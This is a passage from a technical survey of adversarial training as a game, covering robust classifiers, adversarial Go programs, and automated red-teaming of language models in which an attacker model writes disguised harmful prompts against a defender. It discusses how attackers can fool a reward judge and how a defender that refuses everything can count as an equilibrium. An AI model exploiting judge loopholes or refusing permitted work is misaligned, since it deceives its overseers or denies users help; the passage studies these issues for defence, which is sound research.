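The right-hand side must then stay away from zero. Balcan and colleagues show that the total squared weight has a positive lower limit and that the weak features always hold at least this share of it:

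$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{weak}}(\mu_j+\varepsilon)^2}$$

For 2,000 weak features with the averages and budget used above, the formula gives about 35%.

### A robust equilibrium without randomness

At equilibrium, the attacker can use just half its budget on this feature, shifting positive examples by −0.01 and negative ones by +0.01. Both classes then average zero, so the defender's best weight is zero, and with that weight the attacker would gain nothing from any other shift of the feature. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game always has an equilibrium, that every equilibrium gives zero weight to all non-robust features, and that all equilibria have the same classifier.

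Latest-attack training misses this classifier because the best response to any non-zero weight is a full-strength shift. Training on old attacks in the right proportions would find it. If the attacker lowers positive examples by 0.02 three quarters of the time and raises them by 0.02 the rest of the time, their average is 0.75 × (−0.01) + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0, and the defender's best response is again a weight of zero. An equal mixture of the two attacks would leave the average at 0.01 and the weight positive, so the proportions matter here even though the defender ends up with a single fixed classifier.

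Balcan and colleagues reached the equilibrium without a population. The best attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula, so they put it straight into the defender's objective:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1-y\,w^{T}x+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Here λ sets the penalty on large weights. A positive weight *w* on the weak feature adds 0.01*w* to the average margin by which the classifier is right, but the attack takes away 0.02*w*, so the feature isn't worth using. The attack changes along with the weights in this direct minimax training, whereas latest-attack training keeps it fixed while the weights change.

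They compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features, each with a mean and standard deviation of 0.01, and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Latest attack | 100% | 0% |
| Direct minimax | 70% | 70% |

The sum of the weak features explains the first row. In the positive class it averages 20 with a standard deviation of only 0.45, so it identifies the class almost perfectly. Lowering each weak feature by 0.02 moves that average to −20. The weights learned from the latest attack had mixed signs, but the positive ones were larger, probably because the defender learned them when each weak feature averaged 0.03 in the positive class rather than −0.01. These weights therefore gave perfect accuracy on clean data. Direct minimax training relies on the strong feature, which the attacker can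 barely affect.

The test's budget is exactly twice the weak features' average, so it just misses the condition of the non-convergence theorem, which requires more than twice. A fair comparison of safeguards would hold usefulness constant, but the robust classifier loses 30 points of ordinary accuracy.

Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. With an attack budget of 64/255 of the brightness range, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was around 80% for direct minimax training and 20% for latest-attack training. With a budget of 96/255, the figures were around 50% and 0%. At 128/255, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods.

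These tests used five gradient steps, or small weight updates, per round before the attacker moved again. With one step per round, the two methods had similar accuracy under attack. A second step lowered the accuracy of latest-attack training by about ten points, and a third brought the drop to almost 20. The main problem therefore seems to be training for too long against a fixed attack. Adversarial training of image networks usually generates new attacks for every small batch of pictures, which is close to the one-step case. Collecting one set of attacks and retraining until the model resists them all is closer to the theorem's setting.

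The result supports training towards equilibrium rather than against the latest attack. It gives no reason to deploy a random mixture of defences, because the equilibrium defence is a pure strategy.

### When a classifier benefits from mixing

A small change to the attacker can remove the pure equilibrium. In *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), the defender can choose any continuous decision boundary and is scored by the share of examples it misclassifies. The attacker is penalized either for each example it alters or for how far it moves them. The penalty could represent a limit on queries or a wish to avoid detection.

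If attacks carry no penalty, the game can have a trivial pure equilibrium. For example, when two classes have bell-shaped distributions on a line, the attacker moves every example towards the decision boundary, and the defender cannot do better by moving the boundary.

When altering examples carries a penalty, the attacker alters only those it can push over the boundary. Suppose the classifier labels everything above zero as positive, and the attacker can move an example by up to 0.5. If the penalty is per altered example, the attacker moves every positive example between 0 and 0.5 to the negative side. Only negative examples remain in that strip, so the defender should label it negative. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium under either kind of penalty.

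They also prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst case. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Under a second type of attack, the figures were 53% and 35%. These gains may be overstated, since the advantage of randomised ensembles has often shrunk under stronger attacks.

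In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) drop the penalty on attacks and let both sides randomise. In their opening example, half of all examples are negative and lie at 0. The other half are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any example by up to 1. One classifier labels only points below −1/2 as positive, and the other only points above 1/2. Each is wrong on a quarter of the examples without an attack and on all of them under attack.

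Suppose the defender picks one of the two classifiers at random for each example. The attacker can still move every positive example to 0, where both classifiers call it negative. But to disguise a negative example, it must choose between −1 and 1, and each choice fools only one classifier. The error rate falls to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The attacker needs to randomise too, because if it always moved negative examples to 1, the defender could switch to the first classifier and reduce the error rate to 1/2.

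The benefit of mixing depends on which classifiers are available. A classifier that labels everything negative would be wrong on half the examples whatever the attacker did, a lower error rate than the mixture's. No defence can get the error rate below 1/2, since the attacker can move every example to 0. Such a classifier is useless in practice, but it removes the need to mix, as D5 does in the invented matrix.

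Meunier and colleagues' main theorem is more general. It applies whenever the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. If μ is the defender's distribution over classifiers, *Q* is a distribution of examples that the attacker can produce, and *l* is the loss, then

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,Q}[\,l\,]\;=\;\max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,Q}[\,l\,]$$

This extends the minimax theorem to a game with infinitely many classifiers and attacks. There is no *duality gap*, meaning neither side gains from moving second, and the defender can get as close as it likes to the game's value. A best attack always exists, but a best mixture of classifiers may not, so the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria. The best mixture is at least as good as the best single classifier, but it isn't always better.

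The three papers reach different results because they study different games.

| | Balcan and colleagues | Pinot and colleagues | Meunier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of attacking | None | Per example altered, or by distance | None |
| What the defender minimises | Hinge loss (the expression inside the brackets above) and a penalty on large weights | Share of errors | Any bounded loss that meets the continuity condition |
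| Available classifiers | Linear | Any continuous boundary | A general family, with mixtures |
| Result | A pure equilibrium with one robust classifier | No pure equilibrium | Approximate mixed equilibria |

The hinge loss has no upper limit, so Meunier and colleagues' theorem as stated does not cover the linear game, but that game still has a pure equilibrium. Whether a defender should randomise thus depends on the penalty for attacking and on what a single classifier can represent.

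### One adversary or several in robot control

A robot can also overfit to an opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. A single adversary that draws each gust at random from a bell curve doesn't help, because the gusts largely cancel out. Training against two adversaries that behave differently can prepare the robot for a steady wind from either side.

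Vinitsky and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Half-Cheetah and a four-legged Ant. An adversary added forces to the robot's movements, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum, and received the negative of the robot's reward. The researchers compared training with one, three and five adversaries, keeping the total amount of experience the same. In each episode, the robot faced one adversary drawn with equal probability. All adversaries kept learning alongside the robot, so the experiment compares self-play against one opponent with self-play against several. It did not use frozen past opponents or equilibrium weights.

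They then swapped adversaries between training runs, much as Lanctot and colleagues had swapped laser-tag partners. Robots trained against one adversary did well against that adversary and very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained against three adversaries did about equally well against their own and those from other runs.

As with laser tag, this is evidence of less overfitting but doesn't measure exploitability, because no one trained a new attacker against a finished robot. The adversaries in groups of three might also have been weaker, since each had only a third of the experience. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a second test, in which the robots faced eight unfamiliar combinations of friction settings without an adversary. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs. The last column is for robots trained with randomly varied friction and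 mass but no adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Moving from one adversary to three raised the Hopper's reward by 75% but the Ant's by only 2%, and the Ant did no better with five adversaries than with one. On the conditions used to choose training settings, the Hopper's reward was slightly lower with one adversary (1,094) than with none (1,182), but rose to 2,039 with three.

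The last column shows how a fixed mixture can go wrong. The Half-Cheetah trained on randomly varied friction and mass did worst, even on conditions drawn from its own training range. It had learned to do well at low friction by giving up performance in other conditions. When the researchers changed the range of friction values, the same method became the most robust. Training on an average over opponents or conditions allows this trade, and a fixed average cannot correct it. Adversaries that keep learning can shift to the conditions the robot handles badly.

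The Hopper's reward on unfamiliar conditions rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then began to decline, perhaps because each adversary had less experience to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues leave open whether populations work because several adversaries approximate a mixed equilibrium or because having several raises the chance that at least one is strong. To test this, they suggest giving a single adversary a source of randomness, so that it can represent a mixture by itself, and checking whether the population's advantage disappears.

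### Repeated adversarial training in Go

Go is a stronger test because researchers did train new attackers against the finished defenders. It also seems to favour the defender, because the game is zero-sum, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any attacker needs to.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. The adversary used a *cyclic attack*, in which KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's stones and KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Human players can easily learn to avoid this.

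KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from cyclic positions, initially 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The new versions resisted the original adversary, but researchers kept finding others that worked. In early 2024, the developer added positions from two of the newer attacks, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another successful adversary against the updated version.

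They then ran their own contest for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the newest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary levelled off. The adversary then trained against the new, frozen defender. They also trained a Go program based on a *vision transformer*, a different type of network, to see whether KataGo's design caused the weakness.

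The table shows how attackers fared against each defence. *Visits* measure how much the defender searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 64 visits.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, cyclic positions added | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
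| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

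The nine-round defence made attacks harder. The new adversary in the table started from an early version of the original one and had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computation spent on the final defender, but more training did not make it effective at 4,096 visits. A second new adversary also failed when the defender searched more. The ninth adversary, which had developed over all nine rounds, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A developer who tested only with a new attacker at 4,096 visits would have greatly overestimated the defence.

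The contest did not cycle like the one in the invented matrix. Each defender usually beat all earlier adversaries, and each adversary beat all earlier defenders. Tseng and colleagues attribute the defenders' success to their training data, which still contained games from every previous round. Their method was therefore not pure latest-attack training, although it added only the newest adversary each time.

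The final defender already beat the first eight adversaries, while the ninth could beat every defender. An equilibrium computed from the table of results would put most of the attacker's weight on the ninth, so double oracle would have chosen almost the same opponent for the next round. Better weights on the known adversaries would therefore probably have changed little, and the remaining weakness was to attacks that nobody had found yet.

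All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human would need no new idea to counter these variants, but the defender's learning did not transfer smoothly from one to the next. Rings can differ in many ways at once, including how many free points surround the stones and whether the group inside can survive. Training does not reward an adversary for finding a second variant once it has one that wins, so nine rounds may sample only a tiny part of the possibilities. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them.

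Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that produce more varied attacks with less compute. They also list PSRO and *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) among the promising alternatives, but they tested neither on Go. Their experiment shows that a defender can remain exploitable after training against a long sequence of attacks. Because it did not include an equilibrium-trained program, it cannot show that training against a population would have done better with the same compute.

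### Later results

Some later work on Go has changed the network more than the choice of opponents. *ResTNet* (2024) combines transformer layers with the convolutional layers that KataGo used, to help the program connect distant parts of the board. In a test based on 24 games with circular patterns, this reduced the known cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The improvement may not hold against a new attack, since the vision transformer lost 78% of its games against a retrained adversary.

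KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but gives no results against adversaries. KataGo's creator, David Wu, still includes circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs he discusses in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

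*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests defences against an attacker that removes some of a game-playing agent's available actions. Without a defence, the agent's average result under attack was −2.45. Randomly removing actions during training improved it to −1.82, but training against an ensemble of persistent random restrictions gave −2.64, slightly worse than no defence. The paper concludes that an effective defence probably has to protect the situations where losing an action does the most damage. Random attacks can add variety to a population without covering those situations, so the opponent mixture also needs attackers that have learned to find them.

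## What an equilibrium guarantees in a language-model red-teaming game

When one language model attacks another, researchers score the answers with a *reward model*, usually another neural network, because there are no rules that decide the winner as there are in Go. The reward model's scores define the game, so they determine what an equilibrium guarantees.

### The game and its safety theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces the training method Self-RedTeam and proves a theorem about its underlying game. The defender sees the attacker's prompt *a* before writing its answer *d*, and the reward model gives the pair a score *r*(*a*, *d*) between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe one scores at least 0. A refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. Higher scores are better for the defender, whereas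 higher attack success rates in the invented matrix are worse.

A strategy for the attacker is a probability distribution $\pi_A$ over prompts. A strategy for the defender, $\pi_D$, is a complete plan that gives a distribution over answers for every possible prompt. The expected score is

$$V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\;d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

According to the theorem, a defender at Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, including prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt $a_0$. An attacker could then bring the score down to −1 by sending only $a_0$. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score would be −1. But the defender could raise that score to 0 by refusing every prompt. At equilibrium, the defender cannot improve its score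 by changing only its own strategy, so no such $a_0$ exists.

As the paper acknowledges, the theorem does not promise that training will reach an equilibrium.

### Safe in the reward model's judgement

In the theorem, an answer is safe if the reward model judges it safe. If the reward model mistakes a harmful answer for a helpful one, refusing would lower the equilibrium defender's score. Researchers also choose how strict the standard is. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that can label an answer "controversial", and counts such answers as harmful. Under a more lenient rule, the same theorem would guarantee less.

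Self-RedTeam's scoring in training is more detailed than the theorem's. A judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether it is a refusal. The defender gains *h* for a harmless answer and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *f* for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses *f* for doing the opposite.

| Defender's answer | Prompt judged harmful | Prompt judged harmless |
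|---|---|---|
| Refusal | *h* + *f* | *h* − *f* |
| Harmless answer | *h* − *f* | *h* + *f* |
| Harmful answer | −*h* − *f* | −*h* + *f* |

The proof assumes that every harmful answer scores below zero and that every prompt has a safe answer that scores at least zero. Both conditions hold if *h* is larger than *f*. If *h* equals *f*, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless scores zero, the same as a refusal. An attacker that fools the judge by disguising its request would then remove the penalty that the proof relies on.

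In *Chasing Moving Targets*, models trained with Self-RedTeam also did better when other judges scored them and on benchmarks with predefined labels, so simple overfitting to the training judge is unlikely to explain the safety gains. But several judges can miss the same harmful answers, and these tests did not include a search for harmful answers that the training judge wrongly rates as safe.

### Always refusing can be an equilibrium

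A defender that refuses everything scores 0 against every attacker. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show that this defender can be part of an equilibrium if the attacker sends only what they call malicious prompts, for which no safe answer scores above 0. The defender then gains nothing by answering, and the attacker cannot push the score below 0.

An ideal defender, which gives the highest-scoring answer to every prompt, can be at equilibrium with the same attacker. (La Malfa and colleagues call this defender an oracle, but it is unrelated to best-response oracles.) It answers malicious prompts safely and all others as helpfully as possible. A non-malicious prompt would give the defender a positive score, so the attacker again sends only malicious ones, and the score is again 0.

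Both defenders therefore guarantee the value of the game, so both have zero exploitability, even though one is useless. They differ only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. A single malicious prompt is enough to cause this problem, because the attacker can send it every time. If the reward model gave a positive score for declining a malicious request and offering safe help instead, the value would rise above 0 and refusing everything would no longer be an equilibrium strategy.

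The result also holds approximately when the attacker sends a few harmless prompts. La Malfa and colleagues measure the difference between two attackers by their *total variation distance*, the share of probability that one would have to move to match the other. They prove that

$$|V(\pi_A,\pi_D)-V(\pi_A',\pi_D)|\le 2\,D_{TV}(\pi_A,\pi_A')$$

If the defender can gain nothing by answering one attacker, it can gain at most 0.1 by answering another attacker at a distance of 0.05 from the first.

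The criticism applies more to the theorem than to Self-RedTeam's training. In training, the attacker rewrites *seed prompts*, half of them harmful and half harmless, and is penalised if it changes a harmless request into a harmful one or the reverse. A quarter of all training prompts are harmless seeds that reach the defender unchanged. With *h* = *f* = 1, the defender scores 0 for refusing one of these and 2 for answering it harmlessly. Refusing everything is therefore not a best response to any attacker, provided the defender can recognise the harmless prompts. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their analysis and say that nothing is lost, but the seeds matter to the theorem.

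### Safe on average

The proof of the first theorem assumes that the defender gives the same answer every time it sees a prompt. Language models usually sample their answers at random, in which case the argument applies only to the expected score. If the expected score on some prompt were below the value of the game, *v*, the attacker would switch to that prompt. At equilibrium, the expected score is therefore at least *v* on every prompt, but individual answers can still be unsafe.

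The following example is not from any of these papers, but it follows from the definition of equilibrium. Suppose the value of the game is 0, and the defender answers a certain prompt helpfully 90% of the time, scoring 1, and unsafely the other 10%, scoring −1. Its average score on that prompt is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker never sends this prompt because it can hold the score to 0 with a different, malicious one, so the occasional unsafe answers don't lower the defender's score. But a real attacker who wanted only one unsafe answer could send the prompt ten times and succeed with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

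In general, if the best safe answer to a prompt scores *g*, the defender can give unsafe answers with probability *q* as long as

$$(1-q)\,g-q\ge v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le\frac{g-v}{1+g}$$

Up to half the answers can be unsafe when *g* = 1 and *v* = 0, but none can when *g* = 0. The guarantee therefore rules out all unsafe answers to plainly malicious prompts and is weakest for questions with both a useful and a dangerous answer, such as some questions about medicines or computer security. At equilibrium, unsafe answers can remain only on prompts the attacker never sends, because on any prompt it does send, the defender could raise its score by replacing them.

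Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter condition, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. A subgame here is what remains of the game after a particular prompt. The defender's answers must be a best response in every subgame, whether or not the attacker ever sends that prompt:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid a)\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi}\big[r_D(a,d)\big]\quad\text{for every } a$$

Here $r_D$ is the defender's reward. The attacker, in turn, must play a best response to this defender.

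Wen and colleagues prove that if every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, then every answer this defender might give is safe. An average can equal the highest available score only if every answer with positive probability has that score. The fallback guarantees that the highest score is at least zero, so none of these answers can be unsafe. In the example, the defender could raise its average from 0.8 to 1 by always giving the helpful answer, so its original plan is not subgame-perfect. Subgame perfection also rules out refusing every prompt if any prompt has a helpful answer that scores higher than a refusal.

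Wen and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam as a game in which both sides move at once, but its defender, like MAGIC's, sees the prompt before it answers. The two theorems differ mainly in what they require of the defender on prompts the attacker never sends, and training has little direct effect on how it answers those. MAGIC trains its defender on prompts from the current attacker, so how well it answers other prompts depends on how well it generalises. Wen and colleagues consider an exact solution generally intractable for large language models and aim only to approximate it.

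### Why a perfect defender need not mix

In the invented matrix, the defender had to mix three safeguards to hold the attack success rate to 0.433. A defender that can freely choose its answer to each prompt doesn't need to mix. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that changing the answer to one prompt doesn't affect the score for any other, so the defender can solve each prompt separately. La Malfa and colleagues note that a random choice among answers cannot score higher on average than the best of them, so one answer per prompt is enough.

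In the matrix, a defender able to tell the attacks apart could answer A1 as D1 does, A2 as D2 does and A3 as D3 does. It would concede 0.1 to each of these attacks and 0.3 to A4, so this single safeguard would have a worst case of 0.3, which is better than that of the best mixture.

The method that Paulus and colleagues propose, AdvGame, nevertheless has a random defender at equilibrium. It penalises the defender for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before safety training. If β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one, the best defender is

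$$\pi_D^*(d\mid a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(d\mid a)\,\exp\!\big(r_D(a,d)/\beta\big)$$

Because training penalizes the defender for diverging from the reference model, any unsafe answer the reference model might give keeps some probability in the trained defender. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a safe answer worth 1 or an unsafe one worth −1. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the trained defender would be unsafe 1.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value AdvGame uses, it would be unsafe about two times in a billion, although AdvGame's rewards are not on this scale. This randomness comes from the penalty and does not serve to make the defender unpredictable to the attacker. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC also use such a penalty in training, but their safety theorems leave it out.

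The penalty does help in one way, because it also applies to the attacker. At equilibrium, the attacker gives some probability to every prompt that its own reference model might write, as long as the prompt keeps the seed's meaning. The defender then has a reason to answer all of these prompts well, though training will hardly ever sample the rarest ones.

### What makes mixing useful again

The formula above assumes that the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. In AdvGame, it also depends on whether the original request was harmful, which the defender has to infer from the prompt. An invented example shows how hidden intentions can make randomness useful. Two wordings of a question, P and Q, can each come from an honest user or an attacker. Honest users asking P make up 20% of the total and honest users asking Q make up 40%. The other 40% are attackers, who can choose either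 wording. Helping an honest user scores 1 and refusing anyone scores 0. Helping an attacker costs 1 for P and 0.5 for Q. If the defender answers P with probability *p* and Q with probability *q*, its worst-case score is

$$0.2p+0.4q-0.4\max(p,\,q/2)$$

| Chance of answering P | Chance of answering Q | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |

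Answering P half the time is better than any fixed rule, because it helps some honest users without making P more attractive to attackers than Q.

Limited capacity also prevents the defender from optimizing its answer to each prompt independently. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that improves one answer can make another worse. If a network can match any one of D1, D2 and D3 but cannot combine their strengths, the defender again faces the matrix game and benefits from mixing.

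Imperfect generalisation has a similar effect. In one of AdvGame's experiments, a Llama model became much harder to attack, but its rate of answering harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weak attacker that produced too few convincing examples of such prompts. A defender that could choose each answer separately could have resisted the attacks without answering fewer harmless prompts.

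These weaknesses matter more because a company has to commit to its defence before attackers choose their prompts, so attackers can look for prompts that an imperfect model handles badly. Committing first would not hurt a perfect plan, which already contains the best answer to every prompt. Choosing secretly and at random between models with different weaknesses can lower the worst attack's success rate, as it did in the matrix.

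### Whether the game is zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is not a zero-sum game, because a bad result for the defender is not always a good one for the attacker. They want the defender to *deflect* harmful requests, which means giving safe information on a related subject, and to comply with harmless ones. Gibberish does neither, so in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce it. They think this is too easy for the attacker and expect a defender trained this way to be poorly prepared for real misuse.

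AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The table shows the rewards for a harmful request.

| Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Low | High | High |
| Deflection | High | Low | Low |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

The argument is convincing for an attacker who wants dangerous information, but less so for one who wants to disable a service. It applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. If the judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender scores *h* − *f* for it on a harmful prompt. This gives the attacker a higher reward than a refusal but a lower one than a harmful answer. On a harmless prompt, gibberish earns the defender *h* + *f*, the highest possible score, so the attacker has no incentive to provoke it.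 Nothing in the game's reward discourages the defender from producing it, however, so only the other parts of training can keep its answers readable.

AdvGame's results do not settle the dispute. Even the version closest to Self-RedTeam both replaces the zero-sum reward and gives the attacker and defender separate weights, so its better safety scores could come from either change.

*Chasing Moving Targets* defends the zero-sum model by separating the core reward from the extra terms. The scores for harmfulness and refusal are exactly opposed. The remaining terms, which reward both players for a required format and the attacker for keeping the seed's intent, act as limits on the strategies each side may use. If $C_A$ and $C_D$ are the permitted strategies, the game becomes

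$$\min_{\pi_A\in C_A}\;\max_{\pi_D\in C_D}\;V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

In practice, training replaces these limits with penalties. According to the paper, very large penalties would enforce the limits exactly, and sufficiently large ones keep the error bounded. Because the defender's harmlessness rate settles near 100% in training, the paper infers that its penalties are strong enough.

This is a reasonable way to treat the format and seed terms, and a further limit could require readable answers. The paper also claims that its safety theorem carries over unchanged, but the proof needs a repair. The proof compares the equilibrium with a defender that refuses everything, and one of the suggested limits rules out that defender by forbidding refusals of harmless requests. The argument still works if some permitted defender answers every harmless prompt safely and refuses every harmful one. Such a defender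 must be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which it can't do when the harmful ones are well disguised.

Wen and colleagues' theorem does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because its proof uses only the defender's reward. (MAGIC's own rewards are zero-sum apart from a formatting term for the attacker.) The double-oracle algorithm, however, needs a zero-sum game for its linear programs, its bounds and the single value that defines exploitability. With AdvGame's rewards, a population method would need a more general equilibrium solver. Without the penalties that make AdvGame's equilibrium unique, different equilibria could also give the defender different levels of safety.

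## Training one attacker and one defender together

The safety theorems for red-teaming games describe a defender at equilibrium but don't give a method for training one. Several methods train one attacker and one defender against each other to try to approach equilibrium. They differ mainly in how often the two sides take turns and whether they share weights.

### Alternating rounds

MART (2023), short for multi-round automatic red-teaming, alternated between attacking a model and retraining it. It relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, argue that this makes it difficult to keep attacker and defender balanced. They used reinforcement learning for both sides instead, with a separate language model for each. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the safety score of answer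 *y* to prompt *x*, and *N*(*x*) measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones, their game is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-N(x)\big]$$

where π is the defender and μ the attacker. The attacker therefore gains from prompts that are both damaging and new. In each round, the defender trained for 200 steps and then the attacker for 400. The table shows attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts.

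| Defender's training | Anthropic red-teaming prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Alternating rounds, no novelty bonus | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| Alternating rounds with novelty bonus | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

Alternating training alone did only slightly better than training on fixed prompts. Most of the gain came from the novelty bonus. Without it, the attacker settled on a single pattern. The results do not include over-refusal rates, so some of the gain could have come from the defender refusing more often.

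Zheng and colleagues also prove that their method approaches a Nash equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after *T* rounds. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact optimum, and it applies to the average attacker and average defender over all rounds. The practical algorithm returns only the last pair, and the pairs can keep cycling from round to round, so the theorem does not cover the model a developer would deploy.

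### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. Each update trains the model in both roles, with no separate rounds for attack and defense. The model reasons before writing each attack or answer, and each role's reasoning is hidden from the other role and from the judge.

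The judge's labels determine the rewards for harmlessness and appropriate refusal. For each token *t* in a text by role *P*, the training algorithm then computes

$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

Here $R_P$ is the role's reward for the whole text, and the sum penalises departures from a reference model, starting at that token. The algorithm subtracts the role's own average from this number and divides by that role's standard deviation. If the result is positive, the update makes the token more likely.

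Normalising each role's scores separately turned out to be critical. Suppose the defender scores 1 in nine exchanges out of ten and −1 in the tenth, with the attacker scoring the opposite. If both roles were compared with their shared average of zero, nine of the ten attacks would look bad and nine of the ten answers would look good. If the attacker's scores are instead compared with their own average of −0.8, a successful attack gets +1.8 and a failed one only −0.2.

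Self-play alone made the model worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger one, the win rate of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in 30,000 examples of the original model's answers raised it to 38.1% but reversed part of the safety gain. On the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark, the attack success rate was 74.2% before training, 27.2% after self-play and 37.2% after self-play with the added examples.

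The full method, with these examples, lowered the rate on the same benchmark from 86.6% to 53.9% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Over-refusal changed little. Llama answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.4%, and 94.9% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, up from 92.4%. Another defence, LLM-LAT, nearly eliminated harmful answers from the same Llama model but left it answering only 0.4% of the XSTest questions.

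Hidden reasoning mattered most for over-refusal in the Llama models. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained without it answered only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

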